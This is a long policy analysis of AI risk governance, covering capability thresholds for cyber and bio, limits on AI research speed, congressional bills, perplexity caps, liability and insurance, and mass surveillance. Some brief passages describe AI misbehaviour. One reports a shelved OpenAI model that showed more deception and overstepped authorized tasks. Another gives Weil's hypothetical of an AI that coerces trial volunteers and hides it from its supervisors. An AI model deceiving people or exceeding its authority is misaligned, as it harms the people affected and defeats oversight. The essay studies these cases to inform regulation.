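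Under the cyber floor, a model would need extra safeguards if it ever completed the 32-step attack within a budget of 100 million tokens. This test does not depend on the dollar figures. No model had done this before 2026, so the threshold marks a change in ability. People are also less likely to argue over whether a model completed the attack than over a percentage somebody picked.

Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval, the range of success rates consistent with the trials, so that a lucky result does not decide the matter. However, with the type of interval they specify, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds once, so the precaution changes nothing. Missing a dangerous model is a bigger concern than a lucky success. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten trials, and testers would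 need about sixty trials to reduce that chance to below 5 per cent.

Leading models crossed this lowest threshold in April 2026, so it no longer distinguishes them. Anterola and colleagues would add higher thresholds for models that find new software flaws on their own and for models that can break into well-defended targets from start to finish. They think some systems have already reached the first, at least for open-source software. Testers could check today whether a model meets these thresholds, but nobody could enforce them. SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, not for falling short of a common standard.

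The same method does not produce a number for biological weapons. Analysts can estimate the success rate of cyberattacks from incident reports and practice networks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that analysts must use judgment to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm. They have no record they could use to correct those estimates.

AI's effect is also harder to judge because an attacker has to complete several very different stages. Suppose someone has a 50 per cent chance of planning an attack correctly and a 5 per cent chance of succeeding at each of three practical steps. The overall chance is 1 in 16,000. Perfect advice on planning would raise it only to 1 in 8,000. If AI also doubled the chance of success at each practical step, the overall chance would rise to 1 in 1,000.

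Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning. On a test of practical virology, leading models score about 52 per cent and human experts about 22 per cent. Trials that follow the whole process are less conclusive. In Anthropic's trials, people who had help from Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as well as those without it. With Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the warning threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic's reviewers judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small, so both the rise and the later dip may be due to chance.

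The practical steps may also protect less than they appear to. If an attacker can try three independent routes at one stage, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 14 per cent. AI is also starting to help with laboratory work, through software that designs experiments and systems that guide people or robots at the bench.

Anterola and colleagues conclude that there is too little evidence to set a biological floor. They would first want experts to estimate how much AI helps at each of the practical steps and to state their uncertainty. That seems right, but it leaves biological risk, the hazard more likely to cause extreme harm, without a common threshold. In the meantime, regulators would do well to require the companies' own practice of placing a model in the higher tier when its tier is in doubt.

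### Measuring the speed of AI research

Faster AI research could worsen every other AI risk, so a single kind of attack cannot represent its expected harm. Anterola and colleagues therefore set a limit on the speed of progress. A company would cross this limit if its models improved at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months.

This figure comes from reconciling two companies' rules. If r is a normal year's progress, Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate for a year gives extra progress of (2r − r) × 1 = r. OpenAI's threshold of five times the normal rate for three months also gives (5r − r) × ¼ = r. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to fit either threshold.

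Mythos Preview is a test case. It scored 161 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 145 for a model released 134 days earlier. That is a rate of about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress had sped up by a factor of 2.7, well below a factor of five.

The common floor would never trigger if Anthropic's models kept improving at 2.7 times the old rate, even though a full year at that rate would easily exceed the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold. A better rule would add up the extra progress and trigger when the total reached r. At Mythos Preview's pace, that would take about seven months, and the rule would still catch a short burst at five times the normal speed.

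Outsiders would also need to see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its main conclusions about risk openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help competitors move faster. This concern is reasonable, and a similar one arises at chemical plants, where international inspectors see trade secrets and must keep them confidential. A government regulator could examine AI companies on similar terms.

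### Thresholds under competition

A company that stops at a threshold puts itself at a disadvantage, because its competitors can carry on. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February 2026. In its revised policy, Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem" because the danger depends on several developers. Google DeepMind similarly states that its framework will protect society effectively only if other organizations provide similar protection.

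The companies are describing a weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant, but this is only partly accurate. If a leading company would be the first to build a model with a dangerous ability, each month it waits gives others another month to prepare before anyone has that ability. But a company that waits also loses customers and perhaps its lead, which is a good argument for a rule that also binds its competitors.

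Companies do sometimes follow their voluntary standards. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a nearly finished product is a real sacrifice, but OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and decided what counted as passing.

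Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put a time limit on what any company can achieve alone. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI had estimated in October that the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months. A developer cannot recall a downloaded model, and users can remove its safeguards.

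In the illustrative cyber figures, a model open only to vetted users adds $0.32 billion of harm a year, while an equally capable open-weight model adds $135.8 billion, over 400 times as much. If the open-weight model appears six months after the restricted one, vetting has prevented only six months of harm from that level of capability. That delay is useful if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the restricted model finds. It is much less useful in biology, where developing a vaccine and making enough for everyone could easily take longer than six months.

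### Three bills in Congress

Binding rules would remove some of the pressure on careful companies. By early December 2026 members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing and how far the government could go:

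| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | Blocking dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Licensing, with approval needed before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

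The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, already had tiers. Its duties, which included audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, varied with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Size is easy to verify, and tiering by size spares small firms the paperwork. But size is a poor guide to danger if a small firm can download a powerful open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin led the original bill, but Obernolte has not formally backed Trahan's revision.

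The MONITOR Act would require approval before AI models are released, roughly as licensing does for medicines. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current practice. But approval before release comes too late for some risks, because a company can use a model to automate its own research for months before releasing it.

The SAFE AI Act would cover this case by having evaluators test models before companies use them internally. It would also allow CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to require "meaningful human oversight" and to limit either the growth of capabilities or the resources used in development. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It is the only one of the three drafts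 with a Republican sponsor.

Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but see its timetable as the biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Given how much of Anthropic's research AI took over in five months, a regulator could easily spend those 18 months writing standards for models that nobody uses any more. The emergency powers may therefore be the most important part of the bill.

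### Limits that rise with safeguards

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on the limits. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

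*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes has a point if developers decide for themselves whether their safeguards are sufficient, but the criticism is too harsh if somebody independent decides, because a developer who could not satisfy that person would have to stop.

Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed this earlier in November. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to assign a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

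loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

Better predictions give a lower loss. A model that always gave the correct token a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though Pachocki does not know what they will be. Pachocki would have developers commit not to cross a limit until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, as he expects that method to become less reliable.

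Loss has some advantages as a measure. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), it has tracked progress well even as many benchmarks became obsolete. It can also signal abilities nobody has thought to test for, whereas a hacking test measures only hacking ability.

Comparing losses between companies is difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and −ln(probability) sums to 1,000 for each. If one company's system divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other's divides it into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, so only the second model appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of letters instead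 would remove this distortion, provided that both companies used the same text.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. According to Lorica, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a general capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning.

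A limit on pre-training loss could push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the delay to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the measure. Their example is an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. They still think a loss limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and would include it alongside other measures.

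Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three such measures: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power among different uses. Lorica would give the first two at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance. The three measures would help with the gap in Kaplan's objection, since a company that moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning would have to show the shift in its computing figures. Loss seems best suited to the current role of operation counts, which is to flag models that need closer testing. A low loss should trigger that testing, but a high loss alone should not exempt a model from it.

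## Liability and insurance scaled to severity

Thresholds and licences require someone to decide in advance how dangerous an activity is. Liability law lets people go ahead and makes them pay if they cause harm. A company that expects to pay has a reason to take care, and that reason grows with the size and probability of the harm. In principle, this is a proportional regime without tiers, and the state does not need to estimate the expected harm because a court can measure the actual damage afterwards.

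### How the threat of payment produces care

Most accident law follows the negligence rule, under which people pay for the harm they cause only if they took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were. Courts apply strict liability mainly to unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

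The economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, describes the aim of both rules with a short formula. If someone spends x on care, and an accident that does harm h then has probability p(x), society should want the lowest possible value of

x + p(x) × h

Suppose that a quarry company blasts near a town and an accident would do $10 million of damage. It has three options, with these invented figures:

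| Care | Cost per year | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Standard | $300,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $700,000 |
| Maximum | $800,000 | 3% | $300,000 | $1,100,000 |

Under strict liability, the company pays for both its precautions and its accidents, so it chooses standard care, which has the lowest total cost. Under negligence, a court might ask whether each precaution costs less than the expected harm it prevents, a test that the American judge Learned Hand expressed as a formula in 1947. Standard care costs $300,000 and prevents $600,000 of expected harm, so a company that omits it is negligent. Maximum care costs another $500,000 and prevents only another $100,000 of expected harm, so the law does not require it. The company again chooses standard care, because it then pays $300,000 and owes nothing for accidents.

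The two rules lead to different amounts of blasting. If the quarry earns $500,000 a year before these costs, it loses money under strict liability and closes. Under negligence, it keeps a profit of $200,000 while its neighbours bear $400,000 of expected harm. Shavell therefore favours strict liability where it is most important to control how often people do something as well as how carefully they do it.

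Strict liability also suits technologies that nobody yet knows how to make safe. According to *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of Weil's main proposal, a person injured by an AI system must prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system does not count as one. Negligence also gives a developer little reason to invent better precautions, since it owes nothing once it has taken the established ones. Under strict liability the developer pays for every injury, so it gains from any method that prevents injuries.

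### When the damage exceeds the firm

A company cannot pay more than it has. Take a firm worth $10 billion whose work carries a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is

$10 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $1 billion a year

but the firm can lose only its $10 billion, so it expects to pay

$10 billion ÷ 10,000 = $1 million a year

A precaution that cost $50 million a year and halved the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But it would save the firm $500,000, so a firm that cared only about money would not buy it.

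This is the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell (1986) illustrated in *The Judgment Proof Problem* with an electric utility that has $100 million in assets and is considering a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build a plant that is not worth the risk and then spend too little on safety. Shavell also found that when the shortfall is moderate, negligence gives a firm more reason to take care than strict liability does. If the quarry company has only $4 million, going without care costs it an expected $400,000. Standard care would cost it $460,000 under strict liability, including expected payments for accidents that still happen, but only $300,000 under negligence, so it takes care only under negligence. With $2 million it does not take care under either rule. Nor does the $10 billion firm, because its expected penalty of $1 million is far smaller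 than the cost of the precaution.

How much this matters depends on how heavy the tail of the harm is. Suppose accidents do at least $10 million of damage and follow a power law up to a limit of $10 trillion. With a tail index of 2, a firm worth $10 billion would bear more than 99.9 per cent of the expected harm, and liability would work almost perfectly. With an index of 0.5, close to the estimate by Wheatley and colleagues for nuclear accidents, the firm would bear only about 3 per cent, because most of the expected harm would come from accidents that do more damage than the firm is worth.

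### Liability or regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) names four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that the usual division makes sense, with liability controlling ordinary accidents and regulation directly constraining serious hazards to health and the environment.

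For the most dangerous technologies, some of these considerations favour liability and others favour regulation. AI developers know more about their models than any official does, which favours liability. Liability also costs less to run, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator must inspect every year. But no developer could pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, and some injurers would never face a claim because nobody could prove they caused the harm. Nobody has established, for example, how smallpox reached Janet Parker in Birmingham or where the 1977 influenza virus came from. If victims of a laboratory pandemic had a one-in-ten chance of proving its source, even a laboratory with unlimited money would expect to pay for only a tenth of the harm, so it would have too little incentive to prevent it.

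Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, nevertheless argues for making liability the main instrument. He is responding to three researchers who see it as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. He points out that a regulator setting AI safety rules also has to estimate the risk, and has to do so earlier and with less information than a jury that has seen a system fail. This is a good argument for systems that fail in small ways before they fail in large ones, but it doesn't help when the first failure is the catastrophe. Weil also accepts that existing law deters very large harms too weakly, so his case depends on solving the judgment-proof problem.

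### Compulsory insurance

Firms with few assets tend not to buy enough liability insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium covers losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. A firm with $30,000 in assets that insures against a $100,000 claim spends 70% of its premium on such losses. The most familiar remedy is to require insurance, as most places do for drivers. If the law requires full coverage, the premium equals the expected harm, and the firm will go ahead only if the activity is worth at least that much to it.

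The effect of required insurance on care depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell imagines a utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. An insurer can check whether the plant has a safety valve and charge less if it does, but it may be unable to tell how well the utility trains its operators. Without insurance, the utility would train them because an accident could cost it its own $200 million. With full insurance and a premium that doesn't depend on training, it has no financial reason to train them well, so the insurance requirement could make the plant more dangerous.

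The state could instead require firms to own enough to pay for the worst accident. But Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such a rule can keep out people whose activities are worthwhile. A small chemical plant may be able to afford its expected harm of $100,000 but not hold $2 million in reserve. For a hazard that could do $10 trillion of damage, the rule would exclude every company.

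Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models that have more dangerous abilities. A developer who could neither get this insurance nor raise enough money to cover the risk itself could not release the model. Insurers would assess the risk separately, and probably more cautiously, which is valuable if the developer's managers underestimate the danger. The requirement would also, in effect, give insurers the power to license models.

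Insurers are judgment-proof too. An insurer with $100 billion that sold the firm a $10 trillion policy would expect to pay out only $10 million a year, because a claim would bankrupt it. It could charge $20 million, a fiftieth of the fair premium, and still expect a profit. Solvency rules should stop insurers from selling policies they could not honour, but then nobody could sell this one, because the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion in capital combined.

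### Why insurers withdraw

Ordinary insurance relies on clients having their accidents at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each worth $300,000 and with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a year. It expects ten fires a year, at a cost of $3 million. If the fires are independent, more than twenty will occur in only about one year in 600, so reserves of $6 million are nearly always enough.

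Now suppose the danger is an earthquake that would destroy either all the houses or none, and the chance of losing them all is again 1 in 1,000. The expected cost is still $3 million, but the insurer needs $3 billion on hand. If investors want an extra 5 per cent a year for putting that money at risk, the premiums must bring in another $150 million, fifty times the expected loss. Most householders would refuse to pay, and the insurer would withdraw.

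Viscusi and Zeckhauser cite the 2008 mortgage crisis, when banks held huge numbers of loans that were all vulnerable to the same fall in house prices. Fat-tailed losses can make pooling risky even when they have no common cause. If the losses on each policy follow a power law with a tail index of 0.5, the total in a typical year grows with the square of the number of policies, at least until losses approach their upper limit. A hundred policies would then cost the insurer about 10,000 times as much as one, so selling more makes the insurer less safe. Insurers also set prices from past losses, which are a poor guide to fat-tailed risks.

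Insurers have withdrawn from such risks before. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them more than $30 billion, and many then excluded terrorism from their policies. Congress responded in 2002 with a federal programme that shares the losses, up to $100 billion a year. Governments usually pay something after a disaster anyway, so it is sensible to arrange the terms beforehand. But Viscusi and Zeckhauser warn that subsidized cover encourages people to take more risk, for example by building in places that flood.

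### Nuclear power under the Price-Anderson Act

The American Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the longest-running attempt to insure a technology that can cause a catastrophe. Private insurers would not offer enough cover for a reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without a limit on what they might owe. Congress therefore required operators to buy the insurance that was available, promised government money above that, and capped total liability at $560 million. It later replaced most of the government's share with a levy on the industry. In 2024 it renewed the act until the end of 2065.

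The current system pays for harm outside the plant in layers:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The site's private insurers | $500 million |
| Industry levy | Every reactor owner, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5 per cent if needed for claims and legal costs |
| Above the cap | Nobody automatically, though Congress has undertaken to consider further help | No fixed amount |

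With about 95 reactors taking part, the first two layers total roughly $16 billion. An owner pays its share of the levy in yearly instalments of about $25 million per reactor.

Three Mile Island, the worst American nuclear accident so far, needed only the first layer of insurance. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses, reimbursed lost wages and later settled a class action by local residents and businesses. Claims and legal costs totaled about $71 million by the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003. Victims of this moderate accident got help quickly, which is one of the act's main purposes.

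A larger accident would exhaust the money available for compensation. Compensation and clean-up outside the Fukushima plant will cost Japan roughly $100 billion by official estimates, about six times the American cap. After an American accident of that size, the owner of the failed reactor would pay a levy of at most $166 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the damage and no more than the owner of every other reactor would pay. The levy gives owners some reason to watch one another but little reason to be more careful themselves.

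Reactor owners have a stronger motive than liability to prevent accidents, because an accident can ruin the reactor. Cleaning up the damaged unit at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, fourteen times the payments for outside harm. Owners lack that motive when the hazard leaves its source intact, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory without damaging it.

When operators had to buy $375 million of private insurance, Viscusi and Zeckhauser called that sum and similar limits for oil drilling "ridiculously low" and wanted to abolish the caps. Weil rejects the act as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so the law can concentrate on compensation, but nobody has rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He wants developers to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves. That is the right aim, but abolishing a cap makes a company bear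 the risk only up to its own value. With no legal limit on its liability, the $10 billion firm would still expect to pay $1 million a year.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Nobody can collect damages after the catastrophe, so Weil proposes collecting them earlier, in cases where smaller accidents reveal the same danger. In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a disaster averaging $1 trillion, or $2 billion in expected harm. Each participant would therefore receive $100,000 in compensation and another $20 million in punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss.

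The proposal works best when near misses are common. In Weil's example, a developer deciding on a release would expect to pay the full $2 billion only if such a lawsuit were certain. If a release with the same risk had a one-in-ten chance of leading to a lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect.

For the firm worth $10 billion, with $1 billion of expected harm a year, the results are as follows:

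| Near misses that lead to a payment | Award needed | What the firm expects to pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| One in ten years | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| One in a hundred years | $100 billion | $100 million |
| None | No award possible | $1 million |

The firm bears the full expected harm only if it expects a near miss at least once a decade. If it expects them less often, the award needed is more than the firm is worth. But even with one near miss a century, the firm would expect to pay a hundred times as much as it does under ordinary liability, so the proposal could be very useful without being a complete solution.

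American law makes such awards difficult to win. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. The Supreme Court has said that awards of ten or more times actual damages will rarely be constitutional, and in Weil's example the award is 200 times actual damages. Weil has some support from a 1993 case, in which the Court upheld an award 526 times actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. State legislatures could drop the requirement of malice, but they could not override the constitutional limit.

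Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making a large one any less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion below *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He proposes basing the award on how much the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. This is the right measure, but a jury would have to estimate how an untried precaution would affect a disaster that has never happened.

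Such liability also hinders safety research. Confidential reporting of near misses, which NIH plans for laboratories, works only if people can report without fear of punishment. A company that could owe $2 billion for a revealing accident would have a strong reason to settle quietly and keep the details secret. Weil's system needs victims to be able to sue, but lawmakers could reduce this conflict by protecting reports of incidents in which nobody was hurt.

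### Taxing the harm nobody can pay for

Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose a two-tier system in which a single lead firm is strictly liable for all the damage from an activity and must prove that it has enough money or insurance to cover most accidents. They suggest using the worst accident on record as the starting point for that amount. For deepwater drilling, this would be about $20 billion, the size of the fund BP set up after its 2010 spill. The firm also pays an annual tax equal to the expected harm beyond those resources, whether or not an accident occurs.

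The tax works because expected harm is much smaller than actual harm. In an example from Shavell, a firm with $100,000 runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $1 million in damage. It could pay only a tenth of the damage, but it could easily afford a yearly tax of $10,000. The $10 billion firm would pay about $1 billion a year, a heavy tax that a very profitable business could still bear. If the tax fell when the firm reduced its risk, the $50 million precaution would become an excellent investment.

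Officials may know too little to calculate the tax. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suggest letting informed companies, such as insurers or other oil firms, bid to take on a small share of the excess damage, say 5 per cent. If the lowest bid is $50 million, the price of the whole risk is twenty times that, or $1 billion. The taxed firm pays $50 million to the bidder and the other $950 million to the government, which puts it towards compensation.

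This is clever, but the share would have to be much smaller for the largest risks. Five per cent of $10 trillion is $500 billion, more than any likely bidder could pay. Because bankruptcy would limit its losses, a bidder worth $10 billion would expect to lose only $1 million a year on average, and competition could push the bid down to little more than that. The government would then price the whole risk at about $20 million instead of $1 billion. With a share of 0.1 per cent, the bidder would owe at most $10 billion, which it could pay, and multiplying an honest bid of $1 million by a thousand would give the correct price.

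If a disaster would end the financial system, bidders have no reason to charge for even a small share of the risk, because they expect nobody to be around to collect. The government would have to estimate the probability of such disasters itself, and the estimate would be very uncertain because the risks are fat-tailed.

### Pricing the risk of pathogen research

Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, apply the same idea to experiments such as those on H5N1 influenza. An evaluation sponsored by the US government had quantified the risks of such work but only described its benefits, which made the two hard to compare. Farquhar and colleagues propose pricing the risk and adding that to the cost of the research. A central assessor could set the price, or the government could require liability insurance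 and let the market set it. The funder would then decide whether the project was worth the full cost, as it does with any expensive proposal.

Putting a price on risky experiments has some advantages over banning them. A team that could answer its question with a weakened virus would have a financial reason to use one, and nobody would need to draw a line between "dangerous" and "potentially dangerous" experiments. The charge would have to come out of the funder's budget, though, because a cost that appears only on a form is easy to ignore.

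Pricing the risk is difficult because estimates of it differ so widely. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. At $9 million per death, the price for one laboratory would be $18 billion to $12.6 trillion a year. No funder would pay even the lower figure, so the price would amount to a ban. Fouchier estimated one spreading infection in 33 billion years, which would make the price only about $6,000 a year, even if every such infection started a pandemic that killed 23 million people.

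Compulsory insurance would not solve this problem, because an insurer can lose no more than its own capital and would therefore charge too low a premium. Central assessment is better for pandemics. The assessor would still have to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of millions, but it would do so once, in public, and critics could see which assumption produced the price.

### Insurers and lawmakers on AI

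In 2025 some specialist firms started selling cover for particular AI failures, such as a chatbot that gives customers wrong information, while large general insurers became more cautious. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

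An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Businesses that seem unrelated may all rely on the same model, so a flaw in it, like an earthquake, could affect them on the same day.

The developers have little insurance of their own. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering using investors' money to pay possible claims. Requiring developers to insure against a trillion-dollar catastrophe would act as a ban if Congress did it now.

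Lawmakers have so far concentrated on making it easier to sue:

- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties bring cases against AI developers, as Wu reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).
- The draft SAFE AI Act, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues.
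- A model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from the most advanced models. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control.

The SAFE AI rule fits accidents like the one in Weil's drug trial, in which a system does something its operators never asked for. If an AI agent collecting debts broke into a bank's computers without being told to, the bank could claim against the developer. But a rule about unintended actions would not obviously cover a criminal who deliberately used a model to attack the bank.

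The model state bill would be most useful for a disaster that costs a few billion dollars, which a large developer could pay for. A trillion-dollar disaster would bankrupt the developer, so victims would have a strong legal claim but could not collect the full amount. To deter the larger disaster, a legislature would need to add a tax or near-miss damages, or regulate the activity directly.

### Attackers and collapse

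No amount of damages will deter someone who wants to cause the harm, as members of Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" do, and most attackers could not pay for even one death. Shavell suggests prison for people whom losing money would not deter, but prison would not deter someone who expects to die either.

Liability can still influence the businesses an attacker depends on. Shavell describes "gatekeepers", such as lenders and architects, who can stop a dangerous project by refusing to take part, and who will be more careful if they share the liability. A company that sells synthetic DNA could play this role. But if the company is worth $100 million and a careless sale might contribute to a pandemic costing $10 trillion, it could lose at most a hundred-thousandth of the cost of the harm. Requiring it to screen every order would do far more to prevent such a sale than the threat of a lawsuit.

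Damages also require a working legal system. After human extinction there would be no plaintiffs, and after a lesser collapse there might be no courts, no banks and no company left to sue. Managers who care only about money would therefore give these outcomes no more weight than an ordinary bankruptcy, even under the strictest liability law. To change their decisions, the state has to charge for the risk in advance or forbid the activity.

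## Universal surveillance: what it would detect and what it would cost

Bans, licences and lawsuits would not stop someone who is willing to die and can cause a catastrophe with household goods. The state would have to catch that person while they were still preparing. Bostrom illustrates what this might involve with his "High-tech Panopticon", whose name recalls Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate.

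### How the system would work

In Bostrom's scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a neck-worn device with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to an AI system, which identifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the system passes the feed to a "freedom officer" at a monitoring station. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Officers arrest only the few who ignore repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only where other sensors are watching, which includes most buildings and vehicles.

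Software would blur intimate body parts and could hide faces until investigators need them, while AI and human supervisors would monitor the officers for abuse. Encrypting messages would not protect a plotter, because the cameras would record the screen and keyboard.

Bostrom does not estimate the price. He says that if it fell to about $140 per person per year, the world could watch everyone for less than 1 per cent of its GDP. For 8 billion people that is $1.12 trillion a year. Whether it is under 1 per cent depends on how one measures GDP, as figures from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) show:

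| Year | Measure | World GDP | Cost of surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Market exchange rates | $88.5 trillion | 1.27% |
| 2019 | Purchasing power parity | $140.6 trillion | 0.80% |
| 2026 (projected) | Market exchange rates | $126.3 trillion | 0.89% |
| 2026 (projected) | Purchasing power parity | $222.8 trillion | 0.50% |

Purchasing power parity adjusts for lower prices in poor countries. Bostrom's percentage held only on that measure when his paper appeared in 2019, but it now also holds at market exchange rates.

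A price of $140 a year is 1.6 cents an hour, which would have to cover the device, data, AI and officers. Bostrom thinks the system might still save money overall, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

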